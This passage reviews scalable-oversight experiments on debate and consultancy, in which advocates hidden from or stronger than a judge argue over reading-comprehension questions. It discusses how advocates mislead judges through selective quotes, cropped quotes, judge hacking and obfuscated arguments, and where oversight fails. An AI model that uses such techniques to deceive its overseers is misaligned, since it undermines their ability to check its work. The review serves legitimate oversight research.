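# Hidden source texts and stronger base models as stand-ins for advocates more capable than their judge

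## Why experiments need a stand-in for advocates more capable than the judge

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly on human judgments. A person compares answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind that person preferred. This works as long as the person can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once the model outperforms the person at the task, the person may reward answers that only look right. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for this situation. They see no fundamental barrier to AI systems surpassing human level, and they expect supervision to be hard, "with the difficulty increasing as the capability gap widens".

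Debate and consultancy are two protocols meant to help a weaker judge. In both, AI systems argue for answers and the judge decides. To test these protocols, experimenters need advocates (the models or people who argue) who are more capable than the judge, but they also need to know the correct answers to mark the judge's verdicts. These requirements conflict if the advocates outperform everybody, because then nobody can supply the correct answers.

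When this line of experiments began, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) noted in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers could not make the advocate superhuman, so they created a gap in ability by handicapping the judge.

### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. In a debate, for example, a judge who has not read a science-fiction story might have to decide why its captain turns his ship back halfway to Mars. Answer A is that the fuel is leaking, and answer B is that headquarters has ordered him home. The story supports A. The recall order arrives two pages after the ship has turned.

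In a debate, one advocate argues for A and another for B. They write opening arguments, read each other's, and reply, commonly for three rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The advocate for B will quote the recall order, which is real and sounds decisive. The advocate for A can reply that the order came too late to explain anything. Debate rests on the hope that a false case is easier to expose than to defend, so that an opponent who wants to win will do much of the judge's checking. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in the judge's accuracy between simultaneous and alternating turns, even though whoever speaks last cannot be answered.

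In consultancy, a single advocate, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent while the judge asks questions. In the assigned form, the experimenters choose the answer, and half the time they choose the wrong one. A consultant assigned answer B quotes the recall order and doesn't mention when it arrived. The judge can still find the truth, but only by thinking to ask about the timing, and without knowing whether this consultant is honest. Michael (2024), in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes assigned consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training on human feedback. Kenton and colleagues say more specifically that it simulates the worst case, in which the person giving feedback cannot tell correct from incorrect answers at all. They also concede that this makes it easy for debate to beat.

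Open consultancy lets the consultant argue for the answer it would choose. With the captain's story, it will normally argue for A, and the judge does well to agree. But when the consultant has misread the story, it makes a fluent case for B, and neither it nor the judge has any reason to object.

A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores exactly 50% in assigned consultancy, but in open consultancy that judge scores whatever the consultant would have scored alone. The consultant that Kenton and colleagues used chose correctly on 88% of questions about a source text, so a judge who always agreed would also have scored 88%. High accuracy in open consultancy is therefore weak evidence of good judging. A more informative measure is how often the judge rejects the consultant's answer when it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues also ran an open version of debate, in which one advocate defends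 the answer it would choose and an opponent defends the other.

### Sandwiching

The general method for getting both a gap and an answer key comes from *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Cotra suggested choosing a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. Researchers then look for a way for the less capable group to reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one example, software engineers train a model to write short functions, and people who cannot code then try to reach the same performance by some other process. Cotra gave similar examples for economics questions and for translation by people who barely know one of the two languages.

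Bowman and colleagues turned this into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model, without expert help, until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then check whether that confidence was justified. If it was not, the researchers revise the method and repeat the process. They ultimately want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody could run this check on a system more capable than every expert.

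Their own trial relaxed the design in two ways. The participants could only chat with the language model, not retrain it, and an existing multiple-choice answer key replaced the experts. Many debate experiments also use an answer key instead of experts. The participants answered specialised exam questions from a test called MMLU, and questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. The model had 52 billion parameters.

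| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result of the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone, but still fell well short of the experts. The participants sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims because they had little means of checking them.

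These averages leave out two of the ten participants. Working alone, one scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, well above the model. That left no gap for an oversight method to bridge, so the researchers excluded them and acknowledged that doing so biased the sample. The exclusions point to a weakness of sandwiching. The gap depends on who is judging and on finding tasks where some expert still beats the model. Experimenters who want a repeatable gap therefore have good reason to create one artificially.

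### What a capability gap consists of

An advocate can be ahead of its judge in several respects, and an experiment may reproduce one of them while leaving out the rest.

The simplest stand-in is an information gap, in which the advocate has read a story that the judge has not. Giving the judge the story closes this gap. A capability gap is whatever difference would remain after both had read it.

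Factual knowledge is a borderline case. A model that has absorbed the medical literature knows things from documents its judge has not read. But this knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, mixed with everything else it learned in training, and the model often cannot identify the source of a claim. Even with access to the same literature, the judge could not catch up in a reasonable time. Some knowledge may not exist in written form. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures and whose knowledge of proteins far exceeds any person's.

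An advocate may also be better than the judge at reasoning and search. Cotra cites AlphaGoZero, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. Those players can see the whole board and know the rules, but they can't follow enough continuations to see why such a move works. Showing a judge in this position more of the evidence helps little, and an advocate can exploit that with an argument too long for anyone to check, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' trial faced a mild version of this problem. They learned to trust the model's statements of fact and distrust its long chains of reasoning, which was sensible because the model reasoned badly at the time. That approach would be less useful with a model that usually reasons well.

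Another component is persuasive skill, which includes knowing the judge's weaknesses. An advocate that knows no more about the subject than its judge may still win by telling the judge what the judge already believes, or by arguing at a length the judge mistakes for thoroughness. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as part of the difference between a stronger and a weaker model, and uses the term judge hacking for the case where an AI system learns to exploit a judge's biases. Skill at exploiting the judge's errors doesn't help the judge, whereas superior knowledge or reasoning can in principle, if the protocol gets the advocate to share it.

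### The two stand-ins

The hidden-text setup creates the gap by withholding a document from the judge. The advocates read a story or an article, while the judge sees only the question, the answer options and what the advocates choose to present. The judge may otherwise be as capable as the advocates, and can even be another copy of the same model. Long stories work well because experimenters can use careful readers' answers as the answer key, and each new story is again unknown to the judge. This setup reproduces only an information gap, as Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) acknowledge of their own experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Kenton and colleagues object that the lasting difference between people and superhuman systems will probably extend to mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, so an experimental gap should ideally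 come from those as well.

Experimenters can address that objection by showing advocate and judge the same material, say a mathematics problem with two proposed solutions, and using a less capable model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 argue before several weaker models, the smallest of them Gemma 7B. Carro and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as advocates, with judges ranging from small open models to GPT-5.2. In this setup the advocate's advantage includes reasoning and knowledge, and perhaps persuasion, but it is harder to control. An experimenter who withholds a story knows exactly what the judge lacks, whereas benchmark scores show only that one model is better overall, not what it can do on a given question that the other cannot. Carro and colleagues call their benchmark-based measure of the gap limited, and note that the gap was much narrower for some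 judges than for others.

Researchers can combine the two methods by hiding the text from a judge that is also a weaker model than the advocate. A third common method is to sample several arguments and keep the one that a model rates as most persuasive, which makes the advocate more persuasive without changing the underlying model.

### Baselines and the performance gap recovered

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would have been without the debate. The question-only baseline is the judge's accuracy given only the question and answer options. It shows when a judge already knows the story from its training data or when a question's wrong answer is easy to spot. The full-text baseline is the same judge's accuracy given the source text, and it is a rough upper limit on what a protocol could achieve. Carro and colleagues measure the judge's starting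 point differently, by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards.

The performance gap recovered is the share of the distance between the two baselines that a protocol closes:

Performance gap recovered = (protocol − question-only) / (full-text − question-only)

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model judge choosing between two answers scored 48% with only the question, which is no better than guessing. It scored 75.6% after debates and 92.5% with the full text. Debate therefore added 27.6 of a possible 44.5 percentage points, or roughly 62% of the gap.

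The ratio is negative when a protocol leaves the judge worse off than no help at all, which can easily happen when a persuasive consultant argues for the wrong answer. It is also unstable when the baselines are close together. If a judge scores 85% with only the question and 90% with the text, a gain of two points counts as 40% recovered. A judge can also make many mistakes despite a respectable ratio, and the one in the worked example still got about one question in four wrong.

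Equal ratios also don't imply equal achievements. If we use the unaided participants' score as the lower baseline and the published expert estimate as the upper one, Bowman and colleagues' results on timed stories give (76.8 − 48.6) / (93.5 − 48.6), or about 63%. That is almost the same as the ratio for the debates, but Bowman and colleagues' participants had five minutes' access to the story and an assistant that was trying to help them. Khan and colleagues' judge never saw the story and heard two advocates, one of whom always argued for the wrong answer.

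The formula does not apply as it stands when a weaker model judges a stronger one, because the judge already has all the material and so there is no full-text baseline for the denominator. The main baseline to beat is then the question-only one, which shows what the weaker model would have answered by itself. A protocol that fails to beat it has not passed any of the stronger model's ability on to the judge.

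## Withholding the source text from the judge

Questions for the hidden-text setup usually come from *QuALITY*, the reading test that Bowman and colleagues' participants also took. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it around passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), much longer than typical models could process at the time. The people who wrote and checked the questions had read the whole passage. Baseline models in 2021 scored only 55.4%, far behind careful human readers. Annotators working under time pressure could answer only half of the questions.

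### One experiment step by step

Khan and colleagues started with questions about science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain texts. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Because they are fiction, a judge can't work out the answers from general knowledge. The researchers kept only questions with clear answers that were hard to find quickly. Every annotator with unlimited time had answered these questions correctly and rated them as unambiguous, while fewer than half of the annotators given just 45 seconds with the story had chosen the right answer.

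Each question came with four options. Khan and colleagues kept the correct one and the best distractor, the wrong option that careful readers had found most tempting. Language models trained on human feedback tend to be honest, and those told to defend a wrong answer often conceded, which revealed the correct answer to the judge. Using the best distractor gives the advocate for the wrong answer a case to make, because a long story usually contains something that makes that answer look right. Both advocates received nearly identical instructions, which did not reveal whose answer was correct.

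The advocates then read the story and argued for three rounds. They wrote each round's arguments simultaneously, having seen only the earlier rounds. In the main experiments, an advocate produced 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. Advocates could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine for the judge to see.

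The judge saw the question, the two answers and the transcript. Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments, even when they are worse, so Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, which gave the judge at most 900 words in either protocol. Model judges also favour answers in certain positions, so the judge assessed every debate twice, with the answers swapped the second time, to cancel out this bias.

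In the main comparison between models, GPT-4-Turbo was both advocate and judge, so the two roles differed only in their access to the text. Khan and colleagues chose this design for practical reasons. A judge with the same information as the advocates can ignore their arguments and answer from its own knowledge, so hiding the text forces the judge to rely on them. Hiding it also let the researchers use the best judge available. They wanted a strong judge because they had found that weaker models were easily misled by trivial features of an argument.

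### When the judge can skim the story

Earlier experiments on the same questions gave judges some access to the story, and debate did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for correct and incorrect answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, could open the whole story but had only 90 seconds.

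Some judges saw only the story, some saw the story and the excerpts, and others saw the arguments as well. Judges with the story and the excerpts were the most accurate, and those with only the story were the least accurate. Adding the arguments brought no measurable benefit. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments didn't help because the writers had not rebutted each other.

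*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals in a second experiment. One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the distractor replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the distractor argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed, and the opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story can check this, but a judge without it cannot confirm the absence and has to notice instead that the distractor's defender never quotes a mention of them.

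The second experiment used 16 judges, the better-performing half of a larger pool, and gave them five minutes per judgment. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with opening arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. They abstained on 7% or 8% of judgments in each condition. The differences were not statistically significant, even when a new payment scheme encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

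These null results are narrower than the titles suggest. Judges who saw no arguments still had the excerpts the two writers had chosen and time to search the story. The experiments therefore measured how much arguments help someone who already has the relevant evidence, which left little room for improvement. They did not test whether debate can substitute for reading.

### Human debaters and a judge who never reads the story

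*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) withheld the entire story from the judge. The 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotes, and a consultant had twice that allowance. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

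Each judge received a score:

Score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. After two extra rounds, a judge who is 90% sure scores −0.25 if right and −3.42 if wrong. The rule rewards honest probabilities and punishes confident errors. Each extra round lowers the score because, with enough rounds, the debaters could quote the entire story and remove the gap the experiment was meant to create.

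Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). They started with almost no idea of the answer, giving each option a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. Debaters rated some of the official answers as arguable or wrong, so Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect protocol would reach only about 92.5% accuracy. Assuming a question-only baseline of 50%, human debate closed 80% of the gap between that baseline and 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%. Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

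Judges were right 78% of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4 and 80% of the time after GPT-4 consultancies, so debate had no advantage. Much of the reason is that GPT-4 was bad at lying. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. A judge who catches an advocate in a clumsy lie knows which answer to pick. Experiments with advocates this bad at lying make consultancy look safer than it would be with a capable deceiver.

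The scores are less favorable than the accuracies. Human debate averaged −0.89. Human consultancy and both GPT-4 conditions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so judges in those three conditions would have scored higher by answering 50% immediately and stopping. They were right three times in four, but that did not make up for the points they lost to extra rounds and confident mistakes.

The main comparison is also imperfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the group of debaters changed in between. They ran partial checks for this, but with a p-value of 0.04, even a small bias from these differences could be enough to make the result non-significant.

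Michael and colleagues named several changes that could explain why debate helped here when it hadn't before: debates had no fixed length, judges could ask questions, and judges could not skim the story. Khan and colleagues' later results are evidence against the first two explanations. Their model judges did no better after three rounds than after one or two, and their human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. The most likely reason is therefore that judges could not see the story. But the comparison condition had also changed, because Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single unreliable advocate, which is easier to beat than the excerpts from both sides that Parrish and colleagues had used.

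### Language models as advocates and judges

By early 2024, models argued well enough to show the difference that Michael and colleagues had found only between people. Khan and colleagues reported these accuracies with GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate:

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
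| Full text | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The human results come from 21 judges and 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Debate beat consultancy both when judges only read transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The human question-only figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, because judging a question once would influence how a person judged it again. Differences in difficulty between the two sets could explain part of the 28-point gain.

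The human judges in the study never saw the full text. The 89% ceiling comes from Pang and colleagues' readers on a broader set of hard questions, and Khan and colleagues expected careful readers to do better on their stricter selection. For human judges, the performance gap recovered by debate is 97% with a ceiling of 89% and 70% with a ceiling of 100%.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 wrong human verdicts. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had not managed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and receives none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or whether none exists. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to supply any that exists. In 67% of the failed debates, the cause was instead that the advocate for the correct answer had chosen its quotes poorly.

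This suggests that better advocates should improve debate and make consultancy worse. Khan and colleagues tested the idea with 20 versions of four language models, some of which chose among more candidate arguments than others. They ranked the versions with Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two advocates have ratings E₁ and E₂, then the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

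so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Each version received one rating for debates in which it defended the correct answer and another for debates in which it defended the distractor. Advocates were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The judge's accuracy rose along with it. In consultancy, accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

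It is encouraging that the experimenters selected arguments only for their effect on a judge, without using the answer key, because someone supervising a system more capable than any expert would not have one. But the result depends on the correct side gaining more from extra skill than the incorrect side, and in these stories the correct side generally has better evidence. The result also depends on the judge. Of the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate at every level of advocate skill, while GPT-3.5-Turbo became noticeably less accurate when debates ran beyond two rounds.

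### Other hidden texts and weaker judges

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment on QuALITY and added two other kinds of hidden text. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the hidden text was the article. For GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, it was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which the advocates saw but the judge did not. The advocate for the wrong answer therefore had to argue from a document that explained the right one.

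Gemini Pro 1.5 argued before four judges, including a copy of itself. Across the three tasks, three of the judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or with the question alone. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than with the question alone. Every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the text itself. Gemma 7B could find an answer in an article more reliably than it could tell which of two advocates was describing the article correctly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train and test models far more on answering questions than on judging arguments.

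This result qualifies the claim that debate helps weak judges. Most of the positive evidence from hidden texts concerns judges who lack information but can follow an argument. Debate didn't help Gemma 7B, which lacked both the text and the ability to weigh the advocates' arguments about it.

More persuasive advocates also raised accuracy on these tasks, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues' results were more mixed for tasks without a hidden text.

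### What the comparisons rule out

A judge could reach 76% accuracy after a debate without judging well, for example by remembering the stories or by picking up hints from the wording of the options. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% when it saw only the question and options, which is evidence against both explanations. Human judges scored 60%, which suggests that some of the options did give people a hint.

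Consultancy tests whether any 900 words from someone who has read the story would help as much as a debate. For GPT-4-Turbo, consultancy added only 6 points to the question-only baseline, while debate added 28. But the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, so this comparison doesn't show whether debate beats an assistant that is usually right. On the hidden-text tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that open consultancy led to higher accuracy than open debate, because the consultant was usually right and judges mostly agreed with it. Open debate did better in the remaining cases, where judges were much better at rejecting a wrong answer if an opponent had challenged it.

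The full-text baseline checks that the judge can answer the questions. Without it, a low score after a debate might mean either that the protocol had failed or that the judge would have misunderstood the story even with the full text. The baseline also shows that a judge who reads the source does better than one who relies on debate, so the debate results matter for cases where reading it is impossible or would take too long.

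Unlike the other baselines, Parrish and colleagues' excerpts control for the possibility that the evidence helps the judge and the arguments add very little. Khan and colleagues found signs of this in their own study, where the model judge did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together.

### When the judge already knows the story

Hiding a text is pointless if the judge has memorised it. Human judges are unlikely to have done so, because most of the stories date from the 1950s to the 1970s, few people have read them, and Khan and colleagues never used the same story twice with their judges. Language models may have memorised them, because developers train models on large collections of text that may well include Project Gutenberg. Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had seen the stories in training. This did no harm in their study, where GPT-4 only argued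 and was given the text anyway, but they warned that it could be a problem for anyone using a model as the judge.

The question-only baseline is the normal check for this kind of contamination, but it can miss partial memories. A judge that doesn't recall a story from a question and two short answers might still recall it from the names, plot details and word-for-word quotes in a debate transcript. It could then score 50% on the question alone, yet answer partly from memory after reading the debate. One way to test for this would be to show the judge irrelevant passages from the story along with the question and see whether its accuracy rises.

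The result of such a check also applies only to the model tested. Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, so the 48% applies to the GPT-4-Turbo of that time. A judge from 2025 or 2026 may have learned more of these stories, so researchers using one have to measure the baseline again. Stories written after the model's training ended would be safer, but they would need new questions and new readers to answer them.

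The problem is worse with factual texts. Kenton and colleagues noted that models probably know much of what BoolQ asks about, so the judge may not need the Wikipedia article. They recommended the task for quick first tests. Withholding the article may not create an information gap if the judge already knows the answer.

Training a judge adds a further risk, because a judge model rewarded for predicting the correct answer may learn to answer from memory and disregard the debate. It would score well on accuracy, but its verdicts would give the advocates no useful feedback on their arguments. Michael and colleagues suggest training the judge on human verdicts instead, but they are not sure this would be enough.

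In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) hid QuALITY stories from the judge while they evolved debating instructions over 20 generations. They started with 35 sets of instructions in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each generation, new variants written by a language model replaced the less successful half. One version of the experiment rewarded instructions for winning debates, and another rewarded pairs of debaters for leading the judge to the correct answer.

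Instructions selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth, and the gap between their performance on old and new questions was up to 13.94% smaller. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasive advocates can help a judge. But some runs used as few as three questions, and in one run deceptive instructions overtook rational ones in the last two generations. Withholding the story can only guarantee that the judge doesn't see it during the debate. This is weaker than Reedi and colleagues' claim that withholding the story prevents the judge from relying on background knowledge.

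### How narrow the tested expertise is

Like Khan and colleagues, Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only built-in advantage was access to a text. They add that their judges had no strong opinions on the questions beforehand. A judge who already has a firm belief about a political or scientific dispute might respond to a debate differently.

The questions may require little more than finding the right passage. *L-Eval* (2023), which adapted QuALITY for a benchmark of models that read long documents, reports that extracting paragraphs was enough to solve most of QuALITY's questions. The debate experiments used harder selections, and Michael and colleagues excluded questions that one or two sentences could settle. Even so, Kenton and colleagues took it as a warning sign that additional rounds had not helped Khan and colleagues' judges. If the opening arguments already settle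 the matter, the experiment hardly tests whether advocates can expose each other's errors, which is what debate is supposed to contribute. Difficulty also mattered in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where judges were right after 82.5% of debates on easy questions but only 65.7% on hard ones.

Another limitation is that the models in these experiments had been trained in ways that encourage truthful answers, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most with competitive debate experience, but concede that a dishonest debater may have winning strategies these people did not discover.

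Some expertise also doesn't come from a text. Michael and colleagues give as examples an expert's intuition, a speaker's sense of their own language, and patterns learned from thousands of cases. An advocate with such knowledge may be right but have nothing short enough to show the judge. In the QuALITY debates, by contrast, a few sentences from the story were usually enough.

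## What quotes and fact checks let the judge verify

A judge who has not read a story cannot tell an accurate account of it from an invented one. Khan and colleagues point out that an advocate for the wrong answer could describe a different story in which that answer is correct. Hidden-text experiments therefore let the judge check some of the evidence, usually with software that compares the advocates' quotes with the text.

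### How the quote tool works

Advocates in Khan and colleagues' experiment put tags around any passage they quoted. A program then checked whether the quote appeared in the story as an unbroken string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labeled it verified or unverified. The experimenters told the judge to trust only verified quotes, which human judges saw in green, with unverified ones in yellow. The program didn't check quotes without tags, so these also counted as unverified.

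Kenton and colleagues used the same kind of check but asked advocates for a "passage". When asked for a "quote", models often copied a character's line of dialogue, and they found nothing to copy in articles without characters.

Labels help only if the judge takes them into account. Khan and colleagues found that, with their first instructions, the model judge gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones. When they changed only the labels in finished transcripts for 150 questions, the judge's accuracy barely changed. After they made the instructions stricter, accuracy was high when the wrong side's quotes were labeled unverified and low when the right side's quotes were. The judge was now following the labels as intended, but a faulty checker could therefore have reversed its verdicts.

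A match shows only that the words appear in the story. For example, the tool would verify a quote about the captain's recall order, even though the order came too late to explain why he turned back. It would also verify cropped quotes. If the story contained the sentence "Nobody could claim that headquarters had ordered him home", an advocate could quote just the last five words and receive a verified label. The other advocate can protect the judge against this by quoting the whole sentence.

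However, advocates can't use a quote to show that something is absent from the text, such as the bounty hunters in Parrish and colleagues' example. Khan and colleagues partly addressed this by telling advocates to point out when the other side offered no direct quotes.

### Quotes without arguments and arguments without quotes

To find out what the tool contributed, Khan and colleagues ran three versions of their experiment, in which advocates could give only arguments, only quotes, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both advocate and judge. The judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, in debate and in consultancy, because an advocate for the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was much more accurate with quotes alone than with both, so the arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still kept arguments in their main experiments because they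 are more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

Of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire during the preparatory experiments, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding.

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive advocates led to more accurate verdicts. Those advocates also used more verified quotes, and longer ones, while weaker advocates were more likely to invent passages. Khan and colleagues think GPT-4-Turbo's reliable quoting is probably one reason it was so persuasive. Some of what they measured as persuasiveness may therefore be skill at finding and copying evidence.

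Extra rounds of argument did not help Khan and colleagues' model judges either, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut their debates from three rounds to one. Because the advocates write simultaneously, a one-round debate contains no rebuttals, and the judge just compares two separately prepared cases. Consultancy did improve with more rounds, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to go along with the consultant.

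Kenton and colleagues conclude from Khan and colleagues' results that quote verification, rather than argument, seems to contribute most to the judge's accuracy on QuALITY.

Verification cannot fully explain why GPT-4-Turbo judged far more accurately after debates than after consultancy, because consultants used the same tool. The tool can't stop a consultant from leaving out the passage that refutes its case. In a debate, the judge benefits from two advocates searching the story with opposite aims, and the tool prevents both from making up quotes.

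Rebuttals may also matter more than the average results show. Khan and colleagues found that in 26% of the debates human judges got wrong, the advocate for the correct answer had not responded adequately to its opponent. Better rebuttals might have corrected some of those verdicts. The comparison of quotes with arguments also used only GPT-4-Turbo, as both advocate and judge, so human judges might benefit more from the arguments than it did.

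A further control could show how much the opposition between advocates adds. A search program not assigned to either side would choose passages for the judge, with the same total length as those quoted in a debate. If the judge did as well with these passages as with a debate, the advocates would be helping only by finding passages. None of the protocols Khan and colleagues compared includes this control.

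### Evidence that nobody can quote

Kenton and colleagues' second objection is that people supervising superhuman systems may not realistically have a quote checker. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only where advocates can give the judge verified evidence, but they expect any useful form of debate to rest on such evidence. In other fields, advocates could quote trusted sources, use simulators in mathematical debates, or appeal to experimental data in physics.

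This reply is reasonable where such evidence exists, since it would be odd to forbid a supervisor from checking a claim just to make an experiment harder. But Khan and colleagues concede that no tool can easily cite or verify the knowledge stored in a stronger model's parameters. They also leave open whether their approach would work when advocates must draw on a much larger body of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

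Even on stories, quotes were sometimes not enough to show the judge the correct answer. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. (A single debate could have several causes of failure.) Careful readers had agreed on a clear answer to these questions, but they had formed an impression from the whole story that no short passage could convey to someone who had not read it.

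A judge also learns more from a verified quote when the subject is a story than with most other subjects. The text of a story determines what happens in it, so a judge who knows that a sentence is in the text has usually learned a fact. An exact quote from a scientific paper may still be false. Kenton and colleagues' version of GPQA avoids this problem because every quote comes from an expert's explanation that the experimenters already know to be right. Somebody supervising a system more capable than every expert would have no such explanation to draw on.

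When the task is reasoning, quotes may establish nothing important. An advocate can quote every line of a flawed proof exactly, and the tool would verify them all, but the judge needs to know whether each line follows from the ones before it. In the code and logic experiments of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the extra check comes from a critic, a second model that agrees or disagrees with the proposed answer. A judge may simply take the critic's word for it.

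### If the judge simply had the text

Advocates in a hidden-text experiment lose their advantage when the judge can read the document. As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the full text and 75.6% after debates, and even Gemma 7B did best when it read the text itself. Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is best used directly, "even by a weak model", rather than through advocates.

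In practice, then, debate is often the wrong remedy for an information gap. A supervisor who hasn't seen a document can usually ask for it, and a language model can read a 7,000-token story in full. Debate does reduce the reading, since a 900-word transcript is roughly a sixth as long as such a story, but GPT-4-Turbo was about 17 percentage points less accurate when it read the transcript instead of the story.

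GPT-4-Turbo could answer more than nine in ten questions correctly by itself once it had the full story, so on most questions the judge could have reached the advocates' conclusions by reading the same text. The advocates' advantage was mainly that they had the text. If their advantage had been better reasoning, giving the judge the story would have left much of the gap between them open.

Several later papers interpret the results this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) attributes the gains on QuALITY to debate giving the judge evidence from a passage the judge can't see. It traces this idea to the original 2018 debate proposal, which included image-classification experiments where advocates revealed information to a limited judge. Shah and colleagues call the QuALITY judge "artificially limited". They also say that, when no text was hidden, Kenton and colleagues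 found no significant advantage for debate over asking the weak judge directly. Carro and colleagues repeat the concern that verified quotes and privileged access to the text limit what researchers can learn about the benefits theory predicts for debate.

Reedi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a judge without the text must decide solely on the quality of the arguments, so the outcome depends more on reasoning skill. Kenton and colleagues' results offer some support, since the advocates' skill affected verdicts more on tasks with a hidden text than on tasks without one. But Kenton and colleagues suggest this happened because the judges depended on the advocates for information they could not get themselves.

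Reedi and colleagues have a stronger case if "reasoning skill" refers to the advocates. To find the decisive passage in a long story, an advocate must understand the story, know what the judge needs to see, and anticipate what the opponent will quote. Advocates often did this badly, as the failed debates with human judges showed. Such retrieval involves reasoning, and an experiment can measure how well the threat of an opponent elicits it.

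The judge's task is much easier, however, because once it sees the right passage, it needs only ordinary reading comprehension to tell which answer the passage supports. The QuALITY results are therefore good evidence that opposing advocates can get relevant facts to a judge even when one of them is trying to mislead it. They are weak evidence that a judge can supervise reasoning it could not have done itself, because these debates contained very little reasoning of that kind.

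### A fact checker for invented worlds

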